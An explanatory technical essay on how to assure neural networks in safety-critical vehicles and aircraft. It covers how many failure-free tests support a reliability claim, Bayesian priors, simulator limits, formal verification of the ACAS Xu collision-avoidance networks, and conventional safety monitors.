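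To prevent such mismatches, AMLAS requires developers to justify the step from safety requirement to measure. Its stop-sign example shows how hard this is. The safety requirement is to detect the sign in 95% of images, while the network's requirement is a "mean average precision" of 0.90. This score combines how many signs the network finds with how many of its detections are correct. A network that found 90% of the signs, could not find the rest at any setting and never raised a false alarm would score 0.90. It would meet the network's requirement but miss twice as many signs as the safety requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must show that reaching the score guarantees that the original requirements are met, and they list defining precise measures among the method's unsolved problems.

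A conventional requirement usually does not need this step. "Command full braking within a fifth of a second" applies on every occasion, and engineers can derive it from speed and distance. A single late response in a test is a fault that somebody must explain, whereas a 93% threshold allows 7% of cases to fail without explanation. Separate limits for each group of pedestrians, or limits on whole encounters, would narrow the gap. SMIRK's requirement for sequences of five images goes some way towards this, and it is the one requirement that the detector failed as written.

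### Do simulator results carry over to the road?

AMLAS requires a claim that the test platform represents the conditions of use. SMIRK is meant to operate in the simulator, so it easily meets this requirement. If a carmaker put SMIRK in a real car, the claim would no longer hold, and most of the test results could not support the safety case until someone established how the simulator differs from the road.

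The developers identified several differences between the simulation and real conditions. Nothing appears in the simulated scenes unless a script puts it there, so the training images contained almost none of the hedges, bins and shadows that a real camera records. The detector learned to tell people from simple shapes only after the developers added images of a cylinder to the training data. The simulated radar also returns the same echo for every pedestrian and a sphere's echo for every simple shape. The developers think that more realistic echoes might have changed the results of the system tests. In earlier work, some of the developers ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and obtained considerably different results.

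The AMLAS guidance suggests that a simulator may need its own assurance, and that developers should identify where it differs from reality and show that the differences do not matter. Part of this was feasible for the wildfire detector. According to the University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*, the team ran the network on its intended hardware in a simulated mission. This tests whether the satellite's computer runs the network properly. The real satellite images provide separate evidence of whether the network recognises fires.

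Engineers also test conventional brakes in simulators and need to know whether the results hold on the road. But a programmed lidar brake uses only a few quantities, such as distance and closing speed, and engineers can compare their simulated values with measurements from a test track. A network may rely on any pattern in the pixels, including one produced only by the way the simulator draws people. No list of checked quantities can rule this out, so a carmaker would need to test the detector on real images from the car's camera. The carmaker could then recreate some of those scenes in the simulator and compare the detector's results. Where they agreed, it would have some reason to trust the simulator for similar scenes that are too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a fast car.

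## How much can testing show about a neural network's failure rate?

Suppose a carmaker has many recordings of people stepping in front of its cars, and the recordings resemble what the cars will meet in service. It replays them through the braking system and counts the failures. The number of replays it needs depends on the failure rate it wants to claim, and the calculation is the same whether the system contains a neural network or a conventional program.

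### How many tests without a failure?

Call the chance of failure in one encounter p. If the encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The carmaker wants to claim that p is below 1 in 10,000. A system that fails exactly that often would survive 10,000 encounters about 37% of the time, so a clean run of 10,000 would be weak evidence. For 95% confidence, the run has to be long enough that such a system would survive it only 5% of the time:

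(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes three divided by the failure rate.

| Claim: fails less than | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

A few failures do not rule out a claim, but they increase the amount of testing needed to support it. With one failure, the carmaker would need about 47,000 encounters instead of 30,000. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) work through a larger example in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, where a stop-sign detector may miss at most 2 signs in 1,000. To show this with 99.99% confidence using 100,000 test images, the detector must miss fewer than 149 signs, although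 200 misses would match the permitted rate exactly.

For a safety function that is rarely needed, the SIL 4 limit in IEC 61508 is one failure in 10,000 demands, which testing can in principle demonstrate. The standard highly recommends statistical testing at that level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, but another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. For a function in continuous use, SIL 4 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 300 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure, or about 34,000 years.

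### A billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, is the best-known statement of the problem. Their example is a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure, and ten copies running together would take 114,155 years. A single copy would also take 114,155 years at the usual aviation target of one failure in a billion hours. These figures are average waits for one failure, and showing with 95% confidence that a system meets its target would take a failure-free run three times as long.

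Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help much. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as its developers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing first finds the bugs that cause frequent failures, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it lowers the failure rate less.

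Testing is much quicker if the system rarely receives inputs. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, could be tested to their target in 1.32 years. They consider this little help for flight control, which processes about ten inputs a second. But it helps with testing an emergency brake. If someone steps into the car's path once every 100 hours, 300,000 encounters represent 30 million hours of driving, and a computer can replay the encounters without the driving in between.

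Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking what an engineer should believe after a clean run. For someone who starts with no other information, they derive:

chance of surviving another t hours = clean hours so far ÷ (clean hours so far + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of surviving another 10,000 is 9%. An engineer must observe a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance that the next billion will also be failure-free.

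The lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having proposed a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, though later writers often credited them with one. Cheap computers have made long simulated tests feasible, so other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment correctly recognises a failure. That doubt is worse for a pedestrian detector than for a programmed brake, because engineers can calculate when the brake should have engaged, but the detector's right answers come from labels. If those labels omit 1 pedestrian in 1,000, no number of images will support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

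### Can several versions avoid the problem?

A designer might try to build a very reliable system from three moderately reliable versions that vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only once in several billion hours. But the designer has to show that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli suppose that two versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure, and the designer might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

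Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. The same reasoning applies to separately trained networks, since a pedestrian half hidden in fog is difficult for all of them. In experiments, using several versions still improves reliability, but by less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

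### Software that may have no faults

Regulators nevertheless certify airliners, and airliners rarely crash. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that before testing begins, the way developers built and checked the software already gives engineers some confidence that it contains no critical faults.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, call software "perfect" if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. Suppose engineers judge that a simple shutdown program has a 0.9 probability of being perfect. If it is perfect, it cannot fail, so any chance of failure comes from the other case:

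chance of failure = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (chance of failure if the program has faults)

The last term cannot exceed 1, so the chance that the program ever fails is at most 0.1, however long it runs. By contrast, even a very low failure rate makes failure almost certain if the system runs for long enough.

A 10% chance of failure is close to what the aviation target implies. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system failing once in a billion hours has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The risks are distributed differently, though, because a fault in the program, if there is one, might cause a crash in the first month and another in the second.

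Testing reduces that danger, since a program that fails often is unlikely to survive a long test. Suppose the program completes n hours without failing. The chance that it completes another t hours is then:

[0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵗ] ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ]

Nobody knows p, the program's hourly failure rate if it has faults, but an engineer can try every value and keep the lowest chance of success. That chance is at least 97% for a future run as long as the test, and at least 92% for a run ten times as long. For the longer run, an engineer who starts from ignorance would get 9%.

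Bloomfield and Rushby use a prior confidence of 95% and likewise conclude that after a run without failures, another run ten times as long is likely to be failure-free too. They add that on the first day an airline needs only enough assurance to cover the first few aircraft for the first few months, not the whole life of the fleet. Failure-free hours from those months then support a longer period. On this reasoning, 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate at the start.

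The weak point is the 0.9, which is largely a judgement and is plausible only for simple software. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that if a development method has succeeded in all n projects so far, someone with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes would give 0.9. But success here means that a program never fails, and nobody can observe that directly. In 2011 they also complained that engineers do not collect data on how often a property they have "proved" turns out to be false.

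### Why a known error rate matters

A pedestrian detector that missed 12 of 20,000 people in its tests has zero probability of being perfect, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose engineers knew that the detector missed exactly 1 person in a million. Over 1,000 encounters, it would have a 99.9% chance of missing nobody, which is better than the 90% guaranteed for the shutdown program. Over 10 million encounters across a fleet, its chance of missing nobody would be about 1 in 20,000, while the program's would still be at least 90%. The detector may still be acceptable if misses seldom cause injuries, but its safety case has to be based on a failure rate, not on a claim that the failure will never happen.

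This difference has exceptions. A large conventional program with known defects cannot be perfect either, and a small network with a few numerical inputs might be, if someone could prove that its outputs were always right. But perfection is least credible for tasks that need a network because nobody can specify them, such as recognising people.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that confidence in a critical system requires a nearly complete understanding of how it works. They consider such an understanding infeasible for AI and machine learning, so they would guard the AI with simpler systems that engineers can assure. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they apply the argument to cars and say that nobody can assure the accuracy of the model of the surroundings that learned perception builds. In *AI Assurance Needs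 a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they therefore want assurance to concentrate on the safe use of AI instead of on "safe AI", much as Winther and Fredriksen do.

Running 30,000 good tests can support a claim of 1 miss in 10,000, so "cannot be assured" is too strong if it covers every level of reliability. The phrase is correct for the rates that aviation demands for catastrophic failures.

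A guard that may be perfect also makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose a network fails in 1 encounter in 1,000, and a programmed lidar brake has a 0.9 probability of being perfect, meaning that it always stops for anyone in the car's path, even in fog. A collision requires the network to fail and the brake to be imperfect. Fog may make both sensors more likely to fail at once, but it doesn't change whether the brake is perfect. The engineers can therefore multiply 1 in 1,000 by 0.1 to get 1 in 10,000, without assuming that the network and the brake fail independently. They still have to justify the 0.9 with fog included, which may be difficult.

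### Conservative Bayesian inference for networks

Engineers can still use prior knowledge when interpreting a network's test results if they express it as a limit on the failure rate instead of the probability that the network never fails. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires them to state how likely every possible failure rate is. They rarely know this, and a convenient guess can make the answer too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000", and finds the worst result consistent with that statement.

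Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, apply the method to networks. Suppose engineers have the 90% confidence just described, and the safety case needs 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, there is a 0.9 probability that the rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 0.1 probability that it is just above 1 in 1,000. After n clean tests, their confidence is at least:

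0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

Confidence reaches 95% after about 830 tests, compared with 2,995 under the simple formula. The engineers would have needed about 3,270 tests if they had started only 50% sure, and none if they had started 95% sure. The method makes conservative assumptions about anything the engineers leave unspecified, but it doesn't test whether their stated beliefs are justified.

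Zhao and colleagues suggest getting the initial confidence from mathematical proofs that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. They picture the possible inputs as a line, with a stretch around each tested point where the answer is proven to stay the same. If those stretches cover 99.9% of the line, every input on it is equally likely, and the answers at the tested points are right, then the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Engineers then lower their confidence in that limit because the proof tool may be faulty or the right answer may change within a stretch, but how much to lower it is an open problem. Camera images also have millions of dimensions rather than one, so nobody could cover 99.9% of the possible images.

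Zhao and colleagues replace the idea of perfection with a network that makes only unavoidable errors. They divide a network's error rate into three parts: errors because training did not find the best weights, errors because even the best weights for that design are not good enough, and errors that no classifier could avoid, such as those on a blurred shape that one person labels a pedestrian and another a bush. Good development aims to reduce the first two parts to zero. This aim is sensible but much less useful than perfection, because the network would still fail at a steady rate, sometimes when the blurred shape is a person.

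They illustrate the method with calculated examples and leave case studies for later. Salako and Muhammad (2025) have since extended the theory in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deriving further worst-case probabilities that software will run without failing. These results make the calculation more general but do not provide the initial confidence it requires, which is harder to obtain.

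### Adding up the risk region by region

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* uses the tests themselves more efficiently. Its method divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates what share of each region the network gets wrong, and weights that share by how often inputs from the region occur:

failure rate = sum over all regions of (how often inputs fall there) × (share the network gets wrong)

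An invented example with three very large regions shows the arithmetic:

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Share missed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Dusk | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| Fog | 1% | 2% | 0.020% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **0.038%** |

The detector misses about 1 person in 2,600, and more than half of the misses happen in fog. Random testing would include few foggy encounters, but this method lets engineers test in fog as much as they like and then correct for its rarity.

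Many robustness studies test only whether some small change can make the network fail. Almost any large network can be made to fail this way, so finding such a change is little help in estimating risk. Measuring the share of changes that cause failure is more useful, because a safety target also permits a small share of failures.

The result assumes that all inputs within a small region have the same right answer and that engineers know how often inputs from each region occur. Both assumptions are harder to satisfy for images than for a few numbers. Splitting each of just 100 quantities into "high" and "low" gives more than 10³⁰ regions, so engineers have to sample regions or describe images by a smaller set of features. The researchers tried the method on standard image collections, simulated underwater vehicles, a real unmanned ground vehicle and a healthcare application. This range suggests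 that engineers can apply it widely, but a pedestrian detector on a public street would receive far more varied inputs than a vehicle in a planned trial.

### From an aircraft's safety target to a single image

These methods estimate a failure rate, but engineers also need to know what rate to aim for. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives one for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The steps are:

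1. A missing warning counts as a minor failure, because the pilots are also looking for signs. Aviation guidance allows such a failure once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. The safety analysis gives the network's share of that as 4 in 10,000 per flight. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so the limit becomes 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.
3. The camera system gets 12 images in which to find the sign early enough for the pilots to stop. It gives a warning if the network finds the sign in at least 6 of them.
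4. If misses in different images are independent, the chance of 7 or more misses in 12 stays within the limit as long as the network misses the sign in no more than 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.
5. To check the error rate closely enough, engineers need at least 26,393 independent test images, by a formula that Pai describes as pessimistic.

A network that misses 1 image in 10 can therefore be part of a system that misses at most 1 sign in 5,000. If the network misses exactly 10% of images, the calculation gives about 1 missed warning in 20,000. SMIRK's 93% threshold lacked such a derivation. But the calculation covers only missed signs, and Pai acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic.

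The fourth step is the doubtful one, because errors on twelve images of the same sign in the same light are correlated. If glare hid the sign throughout 1 approach in 10, the system would miss 500 times as many signs as the target allows. Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements, as long as nobody uses that assumption to check whether the requirements are met.

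That defence works only if engineers also test whole approaches against the original limit of 2 in 10,000. By the simple formula, they would need about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed warning to have 95% confidence that the system meets the limit. This is a large but feasible programme because the failure is minor and the target is modest. A target 10,000 times stricter would require about 150 million approaches.

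### How many independent tests are there?

Linked errors also weaken ordinary test results. Suppose a carmaker tests its detector on 30,000 images without a miss, but the images show only 300 pedestrians, with 100 images of each. If the detector finds a person in one image, it will probably find the same person a tenth of a second later. In the worst case, the carmaker has only 300 independent tests, which support a claim of 1 miss in 100 people instead of 1 in 10,000 images. The safest remedy is to count encounters rather than images, and to collect them on different streets and days.

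Some dependence between tests will remain, for example if all the encounters come from one city. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how engineers can include their doubts about independence when calculating conservative limits on the failure rate of a system that has passed every test. The carmaker then doesn't have to assume that its tests are independent, though it still has to decide how strong its doubts are.

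### When conditions change

A component's failure rate depends on its environment. In the example with three regions, suppose that in winter fog rises from 1% of encounters to 10%, and clear days fall to 81%. The detector's weights stay the same, but its overall miss rate rises from 0.038% to about 0.22%, nearly six times as high. Engineers can recalculate the total if they have measured each region separately; otherwise they have to test again.

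Kläs and colleagues also allow for conditions that nobody tested. Their stop-sign detector is meant for Germany, but a car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. They estimate that 5 in 10,000 images will fall outside the intended conditions, and assume that the detector fails on all of them. That is a quarter of the permitted failures, so the limit for the tests falls from 2 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. In a test of 100,000 images, the detector could then miss at most about 105 signs, down from 148. The estimate comes partly from expert opinion. It should rise over time as streets and signs change, so a safety case based on it needs an expiry date.

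Changing conditions can also make conventional programs fail, since a new environment can trigger an old fault. But engineers can often tell from the code which conditions matter. For example, a new style of coat will not affect a program that brakes based on lidar readings, though it might affect a neural network that detects pedestrians.

### Retraining

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix for a failure found in testing can make software worse without limit. To be confident that a fix has not made it worse, engineers have to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

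When a conventional program changes, reviewers can sometimes limit the retesting because they can see which functions the changed line affects. Retraining may alter every weight in a network, so a carmaker whose old version handled 30,000 encounters without a failure has no comparable way to show that the new version will behave the same in any of them. In strict statistical terms, none of those encounters count as evidence of the new version's failure rate.

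Replaying the same 30,000 recordings takes little effort, and the carmaker should do it because it may reveal people whom the old version detected but the new one misses. But the recordings lose value as evidence once the developers have trained on them. They also lose value, though more slowly, if the developers train 50 versions and release the one that does best on them. The carmaker therefore needs new encounters for the final test.

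The old results could still be used as evidence if engineers had good reason to believe that the new version was at least as reliable. Zhao and colleagues point to an extension of conservative Bayesian inference for systems whose failure rate changes with an update. As with the other priors, the engineers would have to justify that belief. A higher average score would not be enough, because the new version could score higher and still miss things the old one detected.

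## Can formal proof and conventional monitors make up for what testing cannot show?

A test shows what a network does with one input. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including untested ones, and a conventional monitor can prevent harm when the network is wrong. Researchers have tried both on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. ACAS Xu suits this work because it also has a conventional version, a large lookup table, so researchers know what the networks are supposed to do.

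### Compressing a table into networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same height, and the previous advice. The designers calculated a table of scores for each piece of advice and then thinned it out by a factor of 180, but it still covered 120 million combinations of these values and took up more than 2 GB. That was too large for older certified aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. A version under 120 MB would fit on the older computers.

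In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a network to reproduce a table's scores for each possible piece of advice. Small errors in the scores can swap the best advice with the second best, so they penalised errors that could cause a swap more heavily. This raised the share of turns that the network reproduced from about 73% to more than 90%. The network's advice differed from the table's in 2.02% of all states. The network needed 2.4 MB, whereas a decision tree of up to 100 MB got more than 6% of the advice wrong.

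The network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks of about 11,000 weights each, one for every combination of previous advice and time to equal height. Together they are about as large as the single network, but only one has to run at a time, which makes them slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 1.45 in 10,000, against 1.47 for the table, a difference small enough to be chance. An earlier set of small networks had a rate of 1.85, and inspecting its size and structure would not have revealed the problem.

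ACAS Xa, the sister system for crewed aircraft, has smaller tables that conventional compression can handle. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that ACAS Xa is in service and that Europe approved it in March 2025.

### What a solver proves

A solver is a program that searches for an input that violates a stated property. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

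The two-unit braking network described earlier, which passed its tests with full coverage but would not brake within 4 metres of an obstacle, shows how this works. The property is that the score is above zero for every distance under 20 metres. Each unit either passes on its sum or outputs zero, so the solver can treat these cases separately:

- From 8 to 20 metres, unit 2 outputs zero. The score is 20 − distance, which is always positive.
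- Below 8 metres, both units pass on their sums. The score is (20 − distance) − 4 × (8 − distance), or 3 × distance − 12, which is zero or negative at 4 metres and below.

The solver would report a distance such as 3 metres as a counterexample. No tester has to think of trying it.

Slightly larger versions of the ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that avoids checking most of them. The solver starts with trial values that may be inconsistent with how some units work. It repairs the inconsistent units one at a time, and considers a unit's two cases separately only if several repairs fail. Considering the cases separately for about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

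One of the properties they checked concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. In simplified notation:

**If** the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the intruder is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, its heading is at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own (almost opposite), the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more,

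**then** "clear of conflict" is not the best-scoring advice.

The solver proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied, in about eight hours. The table summarises the ten properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| For a similar intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
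| For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is to turn | 42 | Proved for all |
| For an intruder straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows, the advice is to turn | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four properties each require particular advice in one region | 1 each | All proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
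| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The last failure was a real departure from the table. Simulations had also shown it, and retraining was meant to correct it. When a solver finds a conflict between a network and a property, people still have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

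### Why the proofs had not excluded collisions

Each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advice and on how the advised aircraft moves in response.

The property about the approaching intruder illustrates the difference. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof establishes that the network advises a turn, but the turn comes too late to matter, and the property doesn't specify its direction.

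Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the full control loop. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They then worked backwards from every situation in which the aircraft are at the same height and within 500 feet of each other, calculating where both must have been a second before. They repeated this step to see whether any path led back to an encounter that began outside the system's range of 10 nautical miles. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks.

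The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters without the rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the intruder's path.

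A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network's input jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. Conventional programs can have the same kind of fault, and a reviewer who knew how the angle was encoded might have looked for it.

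Simulation would have been a poor way to find some of these cases. When the aircraft started at different heights, 1.5 million random encounters produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions, so finding one would take about 21 million encounters on average.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The lower limit is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof covers few real flights. At slightly lower speeds, they again found an unsafe encounter.

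They did not analyse the original table, so their results do not show that compression caused the near-collisions. The slow aircraft might also have turned too late with the table, because its range was too short. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) also concludes that a guarantee of safety has to include the motion of the aircraft, and demonstrates such guarantees on simplified systems.

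### How large a network can a solver verify?

In the worst case, the time a solver needs can double with every unit. Modern tools avoid much of this work by calculating limits on what the network can output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. One unit adds them and another subtracts the second from the first, so each result lies between −2 and 2. A crude method gives a range of −4 to 4 for the sum of the two results. But that sum is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. If the property requires a sum below 3, only the tighter calculation can prove it. When the limits are still too loose, the tool divides the problem into smaller parts and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of time.

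With these methods, the largest verified networks have grown from about 13,000 weights to tens of millions. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports more completed proofs than the leading tool achieved unaided, in tests on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million weights. Memory is often the practical limit. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of one very wide layer can take up 4 GB before the calculation starts. They split the work between two graphics processors and completed a proof for a standard image classifier.

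The annual competition for neural network verification tools still limits the difficulty of its problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a total time limit of six hours for each set of problems and call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

SMIRK's pedestrian detector has 7.5 million weights, so its size alone no longer rules out formal proof. Deciding what to prove is harder. For image networks, researchers usually prove local robustness, which means that changing each pixel of a particular image by no more than a small amount does not change the network's answer. Such a proof covers every pattern of slight camera noise on that image, which testing could not do. It doesn't cover the same pedestrian one step to the left, because that changes many pixels by a large amount.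 A proof that the network finds every pedestrian would be far more useful, but nobody can define that property in terms of pixels.

Rounding can also undermine a proof. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their solver's rounding errors prevent a full guarantee. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Ladner and colleagues report that a counterexample must now violate the property with no tolerance to count against a proof, though results very close to the limit may still depend on the software that runs the network. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving that the network meets its requirement with a margin larger than the rounding error on the aircraft's own computer.

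### Keeping part of the table as a safety net

When a network replaces a table, engineers can compare them everywhere and keep the parts of the table that the network gets wrong. Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed this hybrid design:

1. Divide the possible inputs into small boxes, using the values in the table as boundaries.
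2. For each box, use a solver to check whether the network's advice always agrees with the table's.
3. Store the table's entries for every box where the solver cannot confirm agreement.
4. In flight, check first whether the current situation falls in a stored box. If it does, use the table's advice, and otherwise use the network's.

The trial covered 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at the same height and each at one fixed speed. The networks matched the table about 95% of the time.

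In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues studied how the size of the network affects the size of the net. They used simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. They ran the networks on every state in the table's grid, instead of using a solver, and stored each state where the advice was wrong. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Larger ones took up more memory without making reliably fewer mistakes. A poor network is still usable in this design because the net corrects its mistakes, but the net then needs more storage.

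The table below gives the results. For comparison, the last row gives the calculated size of a plain table that stores one byte of advice for each grid state.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid states | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| States where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
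| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain table of advice | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues report large memory savings over the 4 GiB or more that the real ACAS X needs, but their simplified systems have far fewer states. A plain table would give the same advice in less memory than either hybrid, because both hybrids discard the scores and round every situation to the nearest grid state. Each exception in the vertical system takes about 280 bytes, since the net stores the situation as well as the advice. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical total to about 20 MiB, which is less than the plain table would need. In the horizontal system, the networks alone are larger than the plain table.

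The case for using a network at all is weak for these simplified systems. It could be stronger for the real one, where a single part of the horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states instead of 53,792. Christensen and colleagues did not build a safety net on that scale, but they expect one would be considerably larger.

The guarantee is still valuable where a network does save memory. EASA asks developers for a limit on how much worse a network may do on new data. Here the limit is zero, because the engineers have checked every grid state. But this guarantees only that the hybrid agrees with the table. If the table's advice would turn an aircraft into an intruder's path, the hybrid will give the same advice. Between grid states, the hybrid depends on rounding, whereas the solver in the 2021 design covered every point in each box.

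A safety net of this kind needs a trusted reference that gives the right answer for every input, and few enough inputs to check them all. A pedestrian detector has no such reference, and it has too many possible inputs to check.

### Monitors that check for danger

Engineers who cannot list a network's mistakes in advance need a monitor that detects danger as it arises. The idea is older than machine learning. IEC 61508-7 describes a technique called the "safety bag", an external monitor that runs on an independent computer and has its own specification. It is meant to ensure that the main computer's actions are safe, even if they are not correct. A safety bag for a navigation system could let a car take the wrong exit but would stop it from driving off the road.

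Often the monitor hands control to a simple, trusted controller. Suppose a network chooses a car's speed, and a short conventional program can overrule it and brake. Ten times a second, the program assumes that the network is about to accelerate as hard as the car can, at 3 metres per second squared, and calculates whether the car could still stop after that. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car would need:

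- 2 metres before the next check, by which time it would be travelling at 20.3 metres per second
- 4 metres while the brakes respond, which takes a fifth of a second
- 26 metres to stop, braking at 8 metres per second squared

If the nearest obstacle is less than 32 metres away, the program brakes. Otherwise it leaves the network in control until the next check, when the car will still have room to stop. The same reasoning applies at every check, so the car never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the network commands.

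This proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it would hold even if the network chose speeds at random. But it assumes that the lidar measures the distance correctly, the road is dry enough for the brakes to work as expected, and the obstacle doesn't move towards the car. Engineers can support these assumptions with conventional methods, such as testing the sensors and using a lower braking figure for wet roads.

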